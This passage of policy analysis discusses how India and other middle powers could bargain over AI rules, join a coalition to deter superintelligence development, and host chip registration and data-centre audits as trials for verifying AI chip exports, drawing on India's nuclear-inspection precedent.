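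Middle powers could also bargain over the rules. The research group Forethought thinks Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should use the fact that the United States needs their help to beat China. Several of them supply essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought does not include India. More ambitiously, middle powers could join forces to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. The United States or China could break up such a coalition by offering its members separate deals. The 2008 nuclear exception that India accepted was a deal of this kind.

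India's main contribution to a coalition would be its large market for American models, which would strengthen a common demand that developers submit to testing. India could also supply engineers, many of whom already design chips for foreign companies, and test models in languages that other members cannot easily assess.

India could also test verification at home by requiring the companies that supply the IndiaAI Mission's processors to register their chips and admit auditors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as novel. It argues that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for later treaties. Such checks could also reassure Washington about the Chinese customers of Indian data centres.

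India accepted foreign inspectors at 14 reactors when it gained access to nuclear fuel, so it might accept them at data centres in return for a guaranteed supply of chips and a vote on the limits. China would be harder to convince that India could be a neutral inspector. China has opposed India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since India applied in 2016.
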